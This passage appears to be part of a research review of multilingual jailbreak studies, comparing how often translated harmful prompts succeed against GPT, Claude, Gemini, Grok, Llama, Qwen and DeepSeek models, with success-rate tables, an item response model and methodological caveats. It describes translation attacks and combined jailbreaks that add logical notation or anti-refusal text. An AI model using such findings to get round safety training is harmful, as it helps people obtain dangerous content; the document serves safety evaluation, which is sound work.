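|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3% | 22% | 8% | 21% | 14% | 9% | 11% | 20% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1% | 2% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 0% | 1% | 8% | 2.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 8% | 34% | 34% | 47% | 11% | 33% | 58% | 32.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1% | 3% | 6% | 14% | 8% | 5% | 9% | 8% | 7.6% |
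| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 0% | 3% | 7% | 3% | 1% | 10% | 7% | 4.4% |

The averages in the table cover the seven African languages only. The published averages include English and are therefore a little lower.

GPT-5.2 is much safer than GPT-4o in every language tested. GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers in Swahili, 9%, is no better than the 6.35% for GPT-4 on MultiJail in 2023, though the prompts and the judge differ. The 9% is also consistent with Marx and Dunaiski, who found a rate of at most 10% for GPT-4o.

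Plain translation still works against Claude Haiku 4.5. The model looks as safe as the others in English, but its attack success rate in Yoruba is slightly higher than GPT-4's was in Zulu in 2023, even under a stricter definition of success. Testing it only in English and Swahili would have missed most of the problem.

The main doubt about the Claude Haiku 4.5 result is the accuracy of the judge, GPT-4.1. On a sample of replies from five other models, it agreed with native speakers 65.1% of the time overall and 60.6% of the time in Yoruba. Errors at that rate could make the 58% figure much too high or too low. But they are unlikely to explain the whole difference between Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 unless GPT-4.1, which graded both on the same prompts, made very different mistakes on each.

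The team also ran GPT-3.5 Turbo, so three generations of OpenAI models can be compared under one protocol. These results exclude Xhosa and are averaged over three sets of prompts: the translated JailbreakBench prompts, a version adapted to African settings, and a new set of harmful prompts with African themes. Off-target replies are roughly what the 2023 studies called invalid.

| Model | English, success | African languages, success | African languages, off-target | African languages, success as share of other replies |
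|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.9% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 16.5% | 23.5% | 15.8% | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% | 9.3% | 7.6% | 10% |

By the usual attack success rate, GPT-3.5 Turbo was slightly safer in African languages than in English, but only because it misunderstood almost half of the requests. When it understood them, the attack succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 41% in English. The newer models understand more of the requests and refuse far more of them, which suggests that safety training has reached these languages to a considerable extent. GPT-5.2 did well even though the team had used it to screen the third set of prompts and had dropped those it easily refused.

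This is good evidence that OpenAI's models improved, but much of that improvement is general. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered about 40% of these prompts in English, whereas Deng and colleagues found a rate below 1% for their version of GPT-3.5 on MultiJail. These prompts were evidently much harder to refuse than MultiJail's in any language.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest success rates in the same comparison, 2.1% in English and 2.4% in African languages. However, 44.0% of its replies in African languages were off-target, about the same share as for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In English, 21.9% of its replies were off-target, so poor understanding of African languages can't be the only reason for such replies.

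### The multilingual scores of January 2026

The multilingual part of *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models as moderators in 18 languages. The models labelled prompts and replies that others had written as safe or unsafe. GPT-5.2 scored 77.50% and Gemini 3 Pro 67.00%. These scores don't measure jailbreaks, so GPT-5.2's result doesn't mean that it answered 22.5% of harmful requests.

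The scores are averages of F1, a standard measure of how well a classifier works:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of texts labelled unsafe that really are unsafe, and R is the share of unsafe texts that the model catches. Ma and colleagues used two collections of texts and scored prompts and replies separately, so each model has four F1 averages.

| Texts to classify | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
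|---|---|---|
| General safety, prompts | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| General safety, replies | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Regional AI rules, prompts | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Regional AI rules, replies | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Average | 0.775 | 0.67 |

The two models did equally well on ordinary harmful prompts and differed only on the second collection, which Ma and colleagues based on AI regulations and safety guidelines from different countries. On the ordinary prompts, GPT-5.2's F1 varied only from 0.84 to 0.88 across 17 languages, so it seems to recognize harmful requests about equally well in all of them. Recognizing a harmful request makes refusal possible, but a model can still answer it. None of the 18 languages is low-resource, so the results can't be extended to Zulu or Swahili.

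Another part of the report does include Deng and colleagues' translation attack, among the 30 jailbreaks that Ma and colleagues tried on 100 harmful requests. GPT-5.2 withstood all 30 on only 6% of the requests, and Gemini 3 Pro on 2%. The report gives no separate rate for translation, and most of the other attacks have nothing to do with language. These low figures come from pooling 30 different attacks on each request, whereas the 79% from 2023 pooled attempts in four languages.

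### Which results have a 2023 baseline

The table lists each result beside the 2023 figure for the same prompts and languages, where one exists. Neither Yong et al. nor Deng et al. tested Claude or Gemini models, so only the GPT series has a 2023 baseline.

| Test | Later models | Languages | Result | Matching 2023 baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marx and Dunaiski | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | Swahili | at most 10% | 7.94% (GPT-3.5), 6.35% (GPT-4) |
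| Marx and Dunaiski | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite | Swahili | at most 10% | none for these families |
| Marx and Dunaiski | the same five models | Afrikaans, Xhosa, Zulu | at most 10% in each | none |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | MultiJail, gap between low- and high-resource | 0.2 points | 10.6 points (GPT-3.5), 6.6 points (GPT-4) |
| Lee and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro | MultiJail, gap between low- and high-resource | 0.3 and 2.8 points | none for these families |
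| Lee and colleagues | closed models, direct requests | Korean | slightly below English | none |
| Broomfield and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | Welsh, Tamil | 8% to 28% | none |
| Broomfield and colleagues | Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Welsh, Tamil | 0% to 18% | none |
| Broomfield and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro | Welsh, Tamil | 0% | none |
| *TukaBench* | GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 | seven African languages, average | 15.0%, 2.9% | none |
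| *TukaBench* | Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 | seven African languages, average | 32.1%, 7.6%, 4.4% | none |
| *TukaBench* | Gemini 3.1 Pro | six African languages, three prompt sets | 2.4% | none |
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro | 18 languages | no success rate for translation | none |

The table includes no repeat of the most famous 2023 test, by Yong and colleagues, on a later closed model. A search of the preprint server arXiv found no study that repeats it on such a model using AdvBench in Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani and human labels, though one may exist elsewhere. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) compares a new result with Yong and colleagues' 79%, but the new result is for an open-weight Llama model with other prompts and languages.

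Some of the newer results set bounds on the success rate of a similar combined-language attack. In Marx and Dunaiski's test, each of the six models other than DeepSeek gave at most four harmful replies in each of four languages. Even if every harmful reply was to a different prompt, a model's combined rate would be at most 16 out of 47, or 34%. On the translated JailbreakBench prompts, GPT-5.2 gave 20 harmful replies across all seven African languages, so its combined rate is at most 20%. Claude Haiku 4.5's combined rate is at least 58%, because it reached that in Yoruba alone.

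None of the tests above included Hmong or Guarani. Both would be particularly interesting to test again because most of GPT-4's replies in them were invalid. A newer model that reads Hmong well could give a harmful answer or a refusal in many of the cases where GPT-4's reply was invalid.

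## Whether low-resource languages are still the weakest

In both main studies of 2023, English was among the safest languages and jailbreaks succeeded most often in low-resource ones. That order no longer holds for every model. In their May 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues ran MultiJail on 61 configurations of newer models, and 22 gave harmful replies most often in English. GPT models were still often weakest in Swahili or Javanese, and their overall rates of harmful replies were close to GPT-4's in 2023.

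### Sixteen models in 61 configurations

Zhang and colleagues produced the 61 configurations by running 16 models with up to four combinations each of temperature and top-p, two settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words. They sent each configuration all 315 prompts ten times in each of MultiJail's ten languages, including English, which gave 31,500 replies per configuration and 1.9 million in total. The rates below are averages over the ten languages, and each range runs from a model family's safest configuration to its least safe.

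| Family | Models | Configurations | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano | 12 | 4.2% to 6.6% |
| Claude | Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 2.3% to 4.4% |
| Gemini | six Flash and Flash-Lite versions | 24 | 3.5% to 11.8% |
| Grok | four versions of Grok 4 and 4.1 | 16 | 5.3% to 28.1% |
| DeepSeek | deepseek-chat | 4 | 2.9% to 3.0% |

Most of these are their developers' smaller and cheaper models, so the rates can't be carried over to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus or Gemini Pro.

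The sampling settings had little effect on the averages. Each model's rates varied by no more than about 2.5 points across settings, and each GPT model's by no more than one point. Grok's wide range comes mainly from differences between its models. The half of the Grok configurations that reason before answering gave harmful replies to the English prompts 10.0% of the time, compared with 35.4% for the half that answer directly.

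### The item response model

A high jailbreak success rate in Swahili can have several causes. The model may refuse too few harmful prompts in every language, the prompts may be hard to refuse, safety training may not have carried over to Swahili, or a few prompts may have become harder to refuse in translation. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these causes with item response theory, which educational testers use to place students and exam questions on one scale. The language models are the students, the prompts are the questions, and a safe reply is a correct answer.

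The probability of a safe reply can be written as

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = α(θ + δ − β − γ − τ).

The terms are:

- θ, the robustness of the model. A higher value makes a safe reply more likely.
- δ, an adjustment to that robustness for one model in one language.
- β, the hardness of the prompt, meaning how difficult it is to answer safely in English.
- γ, the difficulty of the language, which is the same for every model and prompt.
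- τ, the prompt-specific gap, meaning any extra difficulty that one prompt has in one language.
- α, which sets how sharply the prompt separates robust models from weak ones.

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are all 0 for English. This makes θ in effect a measure of robustness in English, which is one reason why a ranking by θ differs from a ranking by average success rate. For 43% of the configurations, the two rankings differ by ten places or more.

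For example, if a model has θ = 1.5 and a prompt has β = 0.5 and α = 2, then in English z is 2 × (1.5 − 0.5) = 2, and the probability of a safe reply is 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or about 88%. The table shows the results for a language X with γ = 0.3. All the values are invented.

| Case | θ + δ − β − γ − τ | z | Safe | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.5 + 0 − 0.5 − 0 − 0 = 1.0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |
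| Language X, no prompt-specific gap | 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.5 − 0.3 − 0 = 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 27% |
| Language X, prompt-specific gap of 0.5 | 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Language X, a second model with δ = 0.8 | 1.5 + 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.3 − 0 = 1.5 | 3 | 95% | 5% |

The second model is weaker in English than in X, even though X is the more difficult language by γ, because the model's own adjustment outweighs that difficulty.

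The equation alone can't separate γ from τ. Adding 0.3 to γ for Swahili and subtracting 0.3 from τ for every Swahili prompt would leave all the predictions the same. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked 40 anchor prompts whose difficulty seemed to change least between languages, apart from a shift common to all of them, and held their τ close to 0. The anchors' shared shift then counts as the difficulty of the language, and the other 275 prompts can have their own gaps. The fitting method also pulls most of those gaps towards zero while allowing a few to be large.

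The choice of anchors is the weakest step. The usual selection methods either found no anchors or chose ones too similar in difficulty, so the team devised its own method and tested it on simulated data in which they knew which prompts had gaps. When half the prompts had gaps, with a realistic mix of positive and negative gaps, 27% of the chosen anchors had one, compared with 50% under random selection. But when all the gaps ran in the same direction, the figure was 60%, worse than random. If translation into a language makes most prompts harder to refuse, the method could wrongly count part of that effect as the difficulty of the language itself.

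The model predicts replies well. When Zhang and colleagues held back a random fifth of the data, it ranked a safe reply above an unsafe one about 94% of the time, compared with 89% for looking up how often each prompt got a safe reply in each language. But when they held back a whole model family, the lookup predicted that family's replies better than the model did.

The choice of model seems to matter more than the choice of language. Robustness had an estimated standard deviation of 0.70 across configurations, compared with 0.38 for the language adjustments. Taking γ and τ together, most non-anchor prompts were no harder to answer safely in other languages than in English. The share that was harder was 44% in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, the two languages with the least text, and between 17% and 27% in the other seven. These shares leave out δ, which averaged −0.26 outside English, so the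 typical configuration did somewhat worse in those languages than the shares imply. The largest gaps tended to involve physical crimes such as theft, although mistranslation explains some of them.

### Models that were weakest in English

The 22 configurations that were least safe in English include all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones, and two from other families. The count stayed between 19 and 22 when each of the other nine languages replaced English as the reference language.

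Configurations of the same model behave similarly, so it is better to count models rather than configurations. English was the weakest language for six of the 16 models. If all ten languages were equally risky, English would be the weakest for one or two models by chance. But four of the six are closely related Grok models and a fifth is DeepSeek's, so the result mostly reflects two developers' models and doesn't establish a general trend.

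Grok's rates, averaged over its 16 configurations, show how large the reversal can be.

| Language | Grok, attack success rate |
|---|---|
| English | 22.0% |
| Javanese | 15.4% |
| Swahili | 14.7% |
| Bengali | 12.3% |

Bengali was the safest of the ten languages for Grok. In 2023 it had been the weakest for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

English also had the highest rate when Zhang and colleagues pooled all 61 configurations. Grok configurations make up about a quarter of the pool and have the highest rates, so the pooled ranking of languages depends heavily on how many of them the researchers included.

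Other tests give partial support. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scored models from 0 to 1, with higher scores being safer, on 670 English prompts and on a full set of 2,680 prompts in four languages. The full set includes the English prompts, so the score for the other three languages must be calculated as (4 × full score − English score) / 3. DeepSeek V3.2 scored slightly higher in those languages (about 0.53) than in English (0.49), which is the same direction that Zhang and colleagues found. Grok 4.3 scored 0.72 both in English and overall. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lower in the other languages (about 0.49) than in English (0.65). GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores on both sets, so the prompts were too easy to reveal any gap for these two models.

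### Refusal or misunderstanding

A model that can't follow a request in Javanese will seldom give a harmful answer to it, so attacks in low-resource languages could succeed less often than attacks in high-resource ones even without better safety training. Base64 attacks on GPT-3.5 had a low success rate for the same reason.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to look for replies showing that Grok had failed to understand the language. It identified 2.2% of Grok's replies in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese combined, compared with 0.6% in English. Javanese had the highest share, at 4.0%. Removing these replies and the blocked requests from the denominator raised the Javanese rate from 15.4% to 16.1% and the English rate from 22.0% to 22.3%. Most of the gap remained, so outright failure to understand can't explain it.

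The check would miss subtler failures, because it counted any reply that engaged with the content as understanding, even if the reply misread the request. *TukaBench* is more informative here, because its judge labeled off-target replies separately. The table uses the same three prompt sets and six African languages as the earlier comparison of GPT models. The results for Grok 3 and Grok 4 are partial because xAI withdrew both models during the study.

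| Model | Language | Success | Refusal | Off-target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | English | 32.8% | 59.4% | 7.8% |
| Grok 3 | African languages | 31.5% | 45.8% | 22.7% |
| Grok 4 | English | 23.1% | 72.1% | 4.8% |
| Grok 4 | African languages | 9.0% | 78.7% | 12.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | English | 17.9% | 78.7% | 3.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | African languages | 11.6% | 78.1% | 10.3% |

All three models had a lower success rate in the African languages than in English, but only Grok 4 also refused more often. Grok 4.3 refused about equally often in both, and its lower success rate is matched by a rise in off-target replies. Grok 3 refused much less often in the African languages. Among its on-target replies, the success rate was 41% in the African languages and 36% in English, so its small reversal disappears. *TukaBench* therefore supports a real reversal for Grok 4, but much of the other two models'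 apparent safety in the African languages comes from off-target replies.

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested models that answer requests with the help of retrieved web pages. In the four smallest, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in four lower-resource languages. But when asked to summarize the harmful goal in English, these models were right for 99.2% of the English requests and only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in the other four languages, so the rate may have fallen partly because they misunderstood the requests. Closed models did better, but refusals still made up only part of their harmless answers, from 65.6% to 92.2% depending on the language.

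*SomaliBench Eval* (2026) found a similar pattern in Aya-23-8B, a small multilingual open-weight model. The model refused harmful requests less often in Somali than in English, but it also complied with fewer of them, 4% compared with 17%. Many of its Somali replies were neither refusals nor answers. For this model, Somali would therefore look more dangerous than English in a study that reported only refusals, but safer in one that reported only compliance.

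A reply can also be less harmful because it is shorter. In Lee and colleagues' main experiment, Korean replies were on average half as long as English ones. Zhang and colleagues' judge gave worse grades to replies with more usable detail, so brief replies would tend to get better grades. But Lee and colleagues still found less harm in Korean when they sorted replies only into harmful and harmless, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

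Lee and colleagues suggest that a model may treat Korean as a sign of risk, which would apply to models that understand the request well. In their data, there were 1,047 cases where a model complied in one language and refused the same request in the other. In 711 of them, it complied in English and refused in Korean. The prompts included role-play and other jailbreak tricks, some of which may work less well in Korean.

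Another possibility is that the prompts work best in English because people wrote them in English. Zhang and colleagues think this unlikely because all the models received the same prompts. Awkward translations should have affected every family, yet the pattern reversed for Grok and DeepSeek and often did not for GPT. This argument isn't decisive, because a prompt that loses force in translation could make a bigger difference for a model that answers many harmful requests in English than for one that already refuses nearly all of them and has almost no room to improve. That explanation fits DeepSeek less well, since its average rate was only about 3%.

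Zhang and colleagues also repeated the analysis on XSafety and found the reversal again, which makes it less likely that the result depends on MultiJail's particular prompts or translators. But XSafety also consists of translated prompts, and it doesn't include Swahili or Javanese. They say they cannot explain what inside the models causes the reversal. They suggest that developers may have aimed for different balances between helpfulness and safety, which would fit the differences between model families.

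### GPT models in 2023 and 2026

Deng and colleagues used the same prompts and the same ten languages, so their results allow a rough comparison over time. Their published average of 5.96% for GPT-4 covers the nine non-English languages. With English included, the averages are 9.2% for GPT-3.5 and about 5.5% for GPT-4.

| Model | Study | Average over ten languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Deng and colleagues | 9.2% |
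| GPT-4 | Deng and colleagues | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano | Zhang and colleagues | 4.2% to 6.6% |

GPT-4's average is within the range of the newer GPT models, so there is no clear drop from GPT-4 to those models on this benchmark. This is surprising because the prompts have been public since 2023 and developers could have trained on them.

However, GPT-4 was OpenAI's most capable model in 2023, whereas the three later models are small versions built to be fast and cheap. GPT-3.5, the cheaper option in 2023, is arguably a better match for them, and their rates are between about 30% and 55% lower than its rate. Neither comparison covers OpenAI's best recent models. GPT-5.2 did much better than GPT-4o on the TukaBench prompts, and it could well have a lower rate than GPT-4 on MultiJail too.

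The judges also used different definitions of an unsafe reply. Zhang and colleagues counted a reply as unsafe if it refused but still gave some useful detail, and as safe if it offered only general information that nobody could act on. Deng and colleagues asked their judge whether the reply contained unsafe content or directly answered an unsafe request. Under their rule, a vague but direct answer might count as unsafe, and a refusal that included a useful detail might count as safe. It isn't obvious which rule gives the higher unsafe rate overall, but the choice of rule could shift the rate by a point or two, enough to hide a real fall or make one appear when nothing had changed.

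Two other differences probably matter less. Deng and colleagues set the temperature to 0, while the later study used 0.4 to 1.3. However, the averages for the GPT models barely changed within that range. Zhang and colleagues also dropped invalid replies from the denominator. Doing the same for GPT-4 in 2023 would raise its average only from 5.5% to 5.7%.

There may also be a limit to how far the rate can fall. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the 315 English prompts. It rated 45 as harmless or open to a harmless reading, and a good model might reasonably answer some of those.

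### The success rate and the gap from English

A model's average rate of harmful replies and the gap between its languages can change independently. GPT-4's average over the ten languages in 2023 was low, but its low-resource rate was more than ten times its English rate. Attackers gain no such advantage from using low-resource languages with Grok, but this is little reassurance about misuse, because Grok gives harmful replies more often than GPT-4 did in English, Swahili and Javanese, and about as often in Bengali.

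Lee and colleagues' repeat of MultiJail shows the same difference on a wider set of models. The rate was lower in low-resource languages for seven of the 13 models, including GPT-5.2 (by 0.2 points) and Claude Opus 4.5 (by 0.3 points). Pooled over all 13, however, the rate was 24.5% in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones. Both are far above GPT-4's rates in 2023, though the mix of models is different and includes several open-weight ones.

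They report that this 2.3-point difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.24). If all 81,900 replies were independent, a difference this large would be more than six standard errors from zero. The reported p-value is closer to the result of counting each translated prompt once. Counting this way is more cautious because replies to the same prompt tend to be similar, but the result does not rule out a small remaining disadvantage for low-resource languages.

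Their high-resource group also includes English, which Deng and colleagues kept separate. Adding English to the 2023 group widens the gap from 6.6 to 7.2 points for GPT-4 and from 10.6 to 11.5 for GPT-3.5, so the fall to −0.2 for GPT-5.2 is slightly larger than it first appears.

The table compares the gaps. A positive difference means the low-resource languages were less safe. The TukaBench rows use the three pooled prompt sets, which are harder than MultiJail.

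| Models | Test | English | Low-resource languages | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Deng and colleagues, MultiJail | 0.6% | 14.9% | +14.3 |
| GPT-4 | Deng and colleagues, MultiJail | 1.0% | 10.2% | +9.2 |
| Grok, 16 configurations | Zhang and colleagues, MultiJail | 22.0% | 14.1% | −7.9 |
| 13 models pooled | Lee and colleagues, MultiJail | 22.2% (English and three other high-resource languages) | 24.5% | +2.3 |
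| GPT-5.2 | *TukaBench* | 5.8% | 9.3% | +3.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | *TukaBench* | 13.9% | 32.6% | +18.7 |

Some small open-weight models also still give more unsafe replies in other languages than in English. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Llama-3.1-8B gave no unsafe replies to 75 English requests, but gave between five and eight in each of five other languages.

Claude Haiku 4.5's results show most clearly why the three low-resource languages in MultiJail shouldn't be taken to represent all low-resource languages. In Zhang and colleagues' test, its average never exceeded 4.4%, far below its rates in most of TukaBench's African languages. Swahili, the only language other than English that the two tests share, was one of its safest in TukaBench. If Zhang and colleagues had tested Yoruba or Chichewa, English might have looked much safer by comparison, at least for this model.

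Bengali, Swahili and Javanese each have tens of millions of speakers, so a developer has more reason to include them in safety training than to include a language like Hmong. Even TukaBench covers only African languages with more than 10 million speakers.

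## Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek compared with closed models

On identical requests, plain translation has worked far more often on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models than on GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. Results for DeepSeek conflict. Many of the open-weight models are small, which complicates comparisons with closed models because a model that can't answer a request may look safe.

### Llama 2, Vicuna and SeaLLM

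Deng and colleagues tested three open-weight models on MultiJail using translation alone, each with 7 billion parameters. Llama 2 is a safety-trained chat model from Meta. Vicuna is a version of Llama that outside researchers fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations, without specific safety training. SeaLLM-v2 specializes in Southeast Asian languages.

| Model | Language | Unsafe | Safe | Invalid | Unsafe as share of valid replies |
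|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | English | 0.63% | 99.37% | 0.00% | 1% |
| Llama 2 | Nine others, average | 2.82% | 74.71% | 22.47% | 4% |
| Llama 2 | Bengali | 1.27% | 58.10% | 40.63% | 2% |
| Vicuna | English | 57.14% | 37.78% | 5.08% | 60% |
| Vicuna | Nine others, average | 37.28% | 31.04% | 31.68% | 55% |
| Vicuna | Bengali | 23.49% | 1.90% | 74.60% | 93% |
| SeaLLM-v2 | English | 1.27% | 98.73% | 0.00% | 1% |
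| SeaLLM-v2 | Javanese | 6.03% | 81.59% | 12.38% | 7% |
| SeaLLM-v2 | Swahili | 30.48% | 5.40% | 64.13% | 85% |

The usual measure, the unsafe rate, can be misleading for a weak model. Vicuna's unsafe rate in Bengali is less than half its rate in English, yet it gave a safe reply to only 6 of the 315 Bengali requests. Three quarters of its Bengali replies were invalid.

Llama 2's average of 2.82% is lower than GPT-4's 5.96%, but Deng and colleagues warn that this may only reflect Llama 2's many invalid replies. Excluding invalid replies raises its average to about 4%, still below GPT-4's 6%, so they don't fully explain Llama 2's apparent safety. However, the requests it understood may have been the easiest to recognize as harmful. Llama 2 also tended to reply in English whatever the language of the request, which makes it less useful to people who don't speak English.

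SeaLLM-v2 had lower unsafe rates than GPT-4 in all three Southeast Asian languages in MultiJail (Vietnamese, Thai and Javanese). The difference was clearest in Javanese, where the rate was 6.03% for SeaLLM-v2 and 11.43% for GPT-4. SeaLLM-v2 did much worse than GPT-4 in Bengali and Swahili, which it does not specialize in. A small open-weight model can evidently do well in a low-resource language if its developer trains it for that language.

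### Six models on the same requests

Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) make the most direct comparison of open-weight and closed models in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, two sizes of Qwen2.5 and two sizes of Llama 3.1 in ten languages, at temperature 0. They used requests from AdvBench and 200 plain harmful requests from HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark. GPT-4o judged the replies using Deng and colleagues' instructions.

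The table gives the rates for plain requests in English and the three low-resource languages. The B after a model's name stands for billions of parameters.

| Model | Requests | English | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | HarmBench | 4.0% | 8.0% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | HarmBench | 6.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | HarmBench | 11.5% | 44.5% | 17.0% | 47.5% |
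| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 2.0% | 15.5% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 6.0% | 54.0% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | HarmBench | 13.5% | 38.0% | 33.0% | 49.5% |
| GPT-4o | AdvBench | 0.19% | 0.77% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | AdvBench | 0.38% | 0.77% | 1.54% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AdvBench | 0.58% | 27.69% | 36.15% | 51.15% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 0.00% | 1.54% | 44.81% | 17.69% |
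| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 1.73% | 51.92% | 34.81% | 34.04% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | AdvBench | 3.65% | 18.65% | 21.73% | 35.19% |

The open-weight models' rates, averaged over the three low-resource languages, range from 30% to 50% on HarmBench and from 21% to 40% on AdvBench. Both closed models average below 6% on HarmBench and below 1% on AdvBench.

The open-weight models do much better in English, where Qwen2.5 14B has a lower rate than GPT-4o on both sets. They can refuse these requests, but they do so less reliably in other languages. Llama 3.1 8B has this problem even in languages with far more resources than the low-resource group, with HarmBench rates of 42.5% in Korean and 46.5% in Turkish.

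Atil and colleagues did not report how many replies were invalid. The HarmBench rates are all multiples of half a percent, so they must be calculated over all 200 requests, including those with invalid replies. The open-weight models' rates among valid replies could therefore be higher. Native speakers checked a sample of the labels in every language except Swahili, so the Swahili rates are less certain.

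The AdvBench results also have a 2023 baseline, because Yong and colleagues sent the same 520 requests to GPT-4 and the two studies share three non-English languages.

| Language | GPT-4, Yong and colleagues | GPT-4o, Atil and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Atil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 13.27% | 0.77% | 51.92% |
| Arabic | 3.65% | 0.19% | 4.23% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 2.69% | 0.19% | 3.46% |

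In Bengali, the number of successful jailbreaks fell from 69 with GPT-4 to 4 with GPT-4o. Yong and colleagues' looser definition of success may account for part of the fall, but probably not all of it. OpenAI could also have trained GPT-4o on the public AdvBench requests. Llama 3.1 8B was released a year after this version of GPT-4, but the jailbreak success rate in Bengali was nearly four times as high with Llama as with GPT-4.

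Atil and colleagues also combined the translated requests with two jailbreak methods. One rewrites the request in logical notation, and the other adds text designed to prevent a refusal. Both usually raised the success rate, and on the open-weight models they often reversed the ranking of languages by success rate. With the anti-refusal text, Qwen2.5 14B's HarmBench rate rose to 99.5% in English but only 71.0% in Telugu. Atil and colleagues suggest that models follow such complicated prompts better in high-resource languages.

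On the closed models, language had a much larger effect with the same text than with plain requests. GPT-4o's HarmBench rate was 15.0% in English and 82.0% in Bengali. Claude Sonnet 4 gave no harmful answers in English, but its rate in Swahili was 47.5%. The models' resistance to plain translation is evidently a poor predictor of their resistance to combined attacks.

### Model size and capability

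Atil and colleagues compared the two sizes of each open-weight model across all ten languages, pooling results from plain requests and both jailbreaks. Llama 3.1 70B was safer than the 8B version (p = 0.04), but the two Qwen models did not differ significantly (p = 0.31).

For plain requests alone, model size has a less regular effect. Llama 3.1 70B answered fewer requests than the 8B version in Bengali and Swahili but about twice as many in English. Qwen2.5 14B was much safer than the 7B version in Bengali but less safe in Swahili. The larger Qwen model may have understood more of the Swahili requests without learning to refuse them, but testing this would require the invalid rates. Even Llama 3.1 70B answered 38% of the HarmBench requests in Bengali, compared with 8% for GPT-4o.

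In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 59 open-weight models with between 135 million and 5 billion parameters. When asked 70 harmful questions with no jailbreak added, 22 of the models gave harmful answers more than half the time. Among these models, robustness depended more on training data and methods than on size. Google's Gemma and Microsoft's Phi-3 models, for instance, resisted attacks relatively well despite being in the same size range as the others. Because the study covered only small models, it can't rule out an advantage for models a hundred times larger.

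Wang, He and colleagues also explain why weak models are hard to score. Some, such as the TinyLlama models, repeat the same sentences because they can't write anything better. An automatic judge may miss harm that a person would recognize in this repetitive or garbled text. The researchers therefore also measure fluency and repetition.

*TukaBench* reports that human annotators found fewer successful attacks in Igbo and Amharic than in Swahili, but warns against reading this as evidence that models are safer in those languages.

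In Atil and colleagues' test, lower general accuracy in a language generally went with a higher rate of unsafe answers on HarmBench (a correlation of −0.70). This fits mismatched generalization if most of these models understood enough Bengali or Telugu to answer a harmful request. The older models Llama 2 and Vicuna more often produced nonsense.

### Refusals in 18 languages

Two 2026 studies looked for the cause in the internal activations of small open-weight models, and the larger one also measured attack success rates. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) took 385 requests from AdvBench and wrote a harmless counterpart for each, with similar wording and length. They translated them into 17 other languages with Google Translate and tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and the multilingual Aya Expanse 8B.

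The languages were sorted into four tiers by resource level. The lowest contains Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guarani and Javanese, and Swahili is in the tier above.

| Model | Average in the lowest tier, plain translation | Rates in individual languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | nearly 80% | Yoruba 100%, Scottish Gaelic 98%, Zulu 97% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | about 55% | Swahili 96%, Scottish Gaelic 90%, Yoruba 75% |
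| Aya Expanse 8B | about 35% | Swahili 95% |

Llama's average in the highest tier, which includes English, was about 8%. The lowest tier includes three of the four low-resource languages that Yong and colleagues tried on GPT-4, also with AdvBench requests, so *Minionese* partly repeats their test, but on open-weight models.

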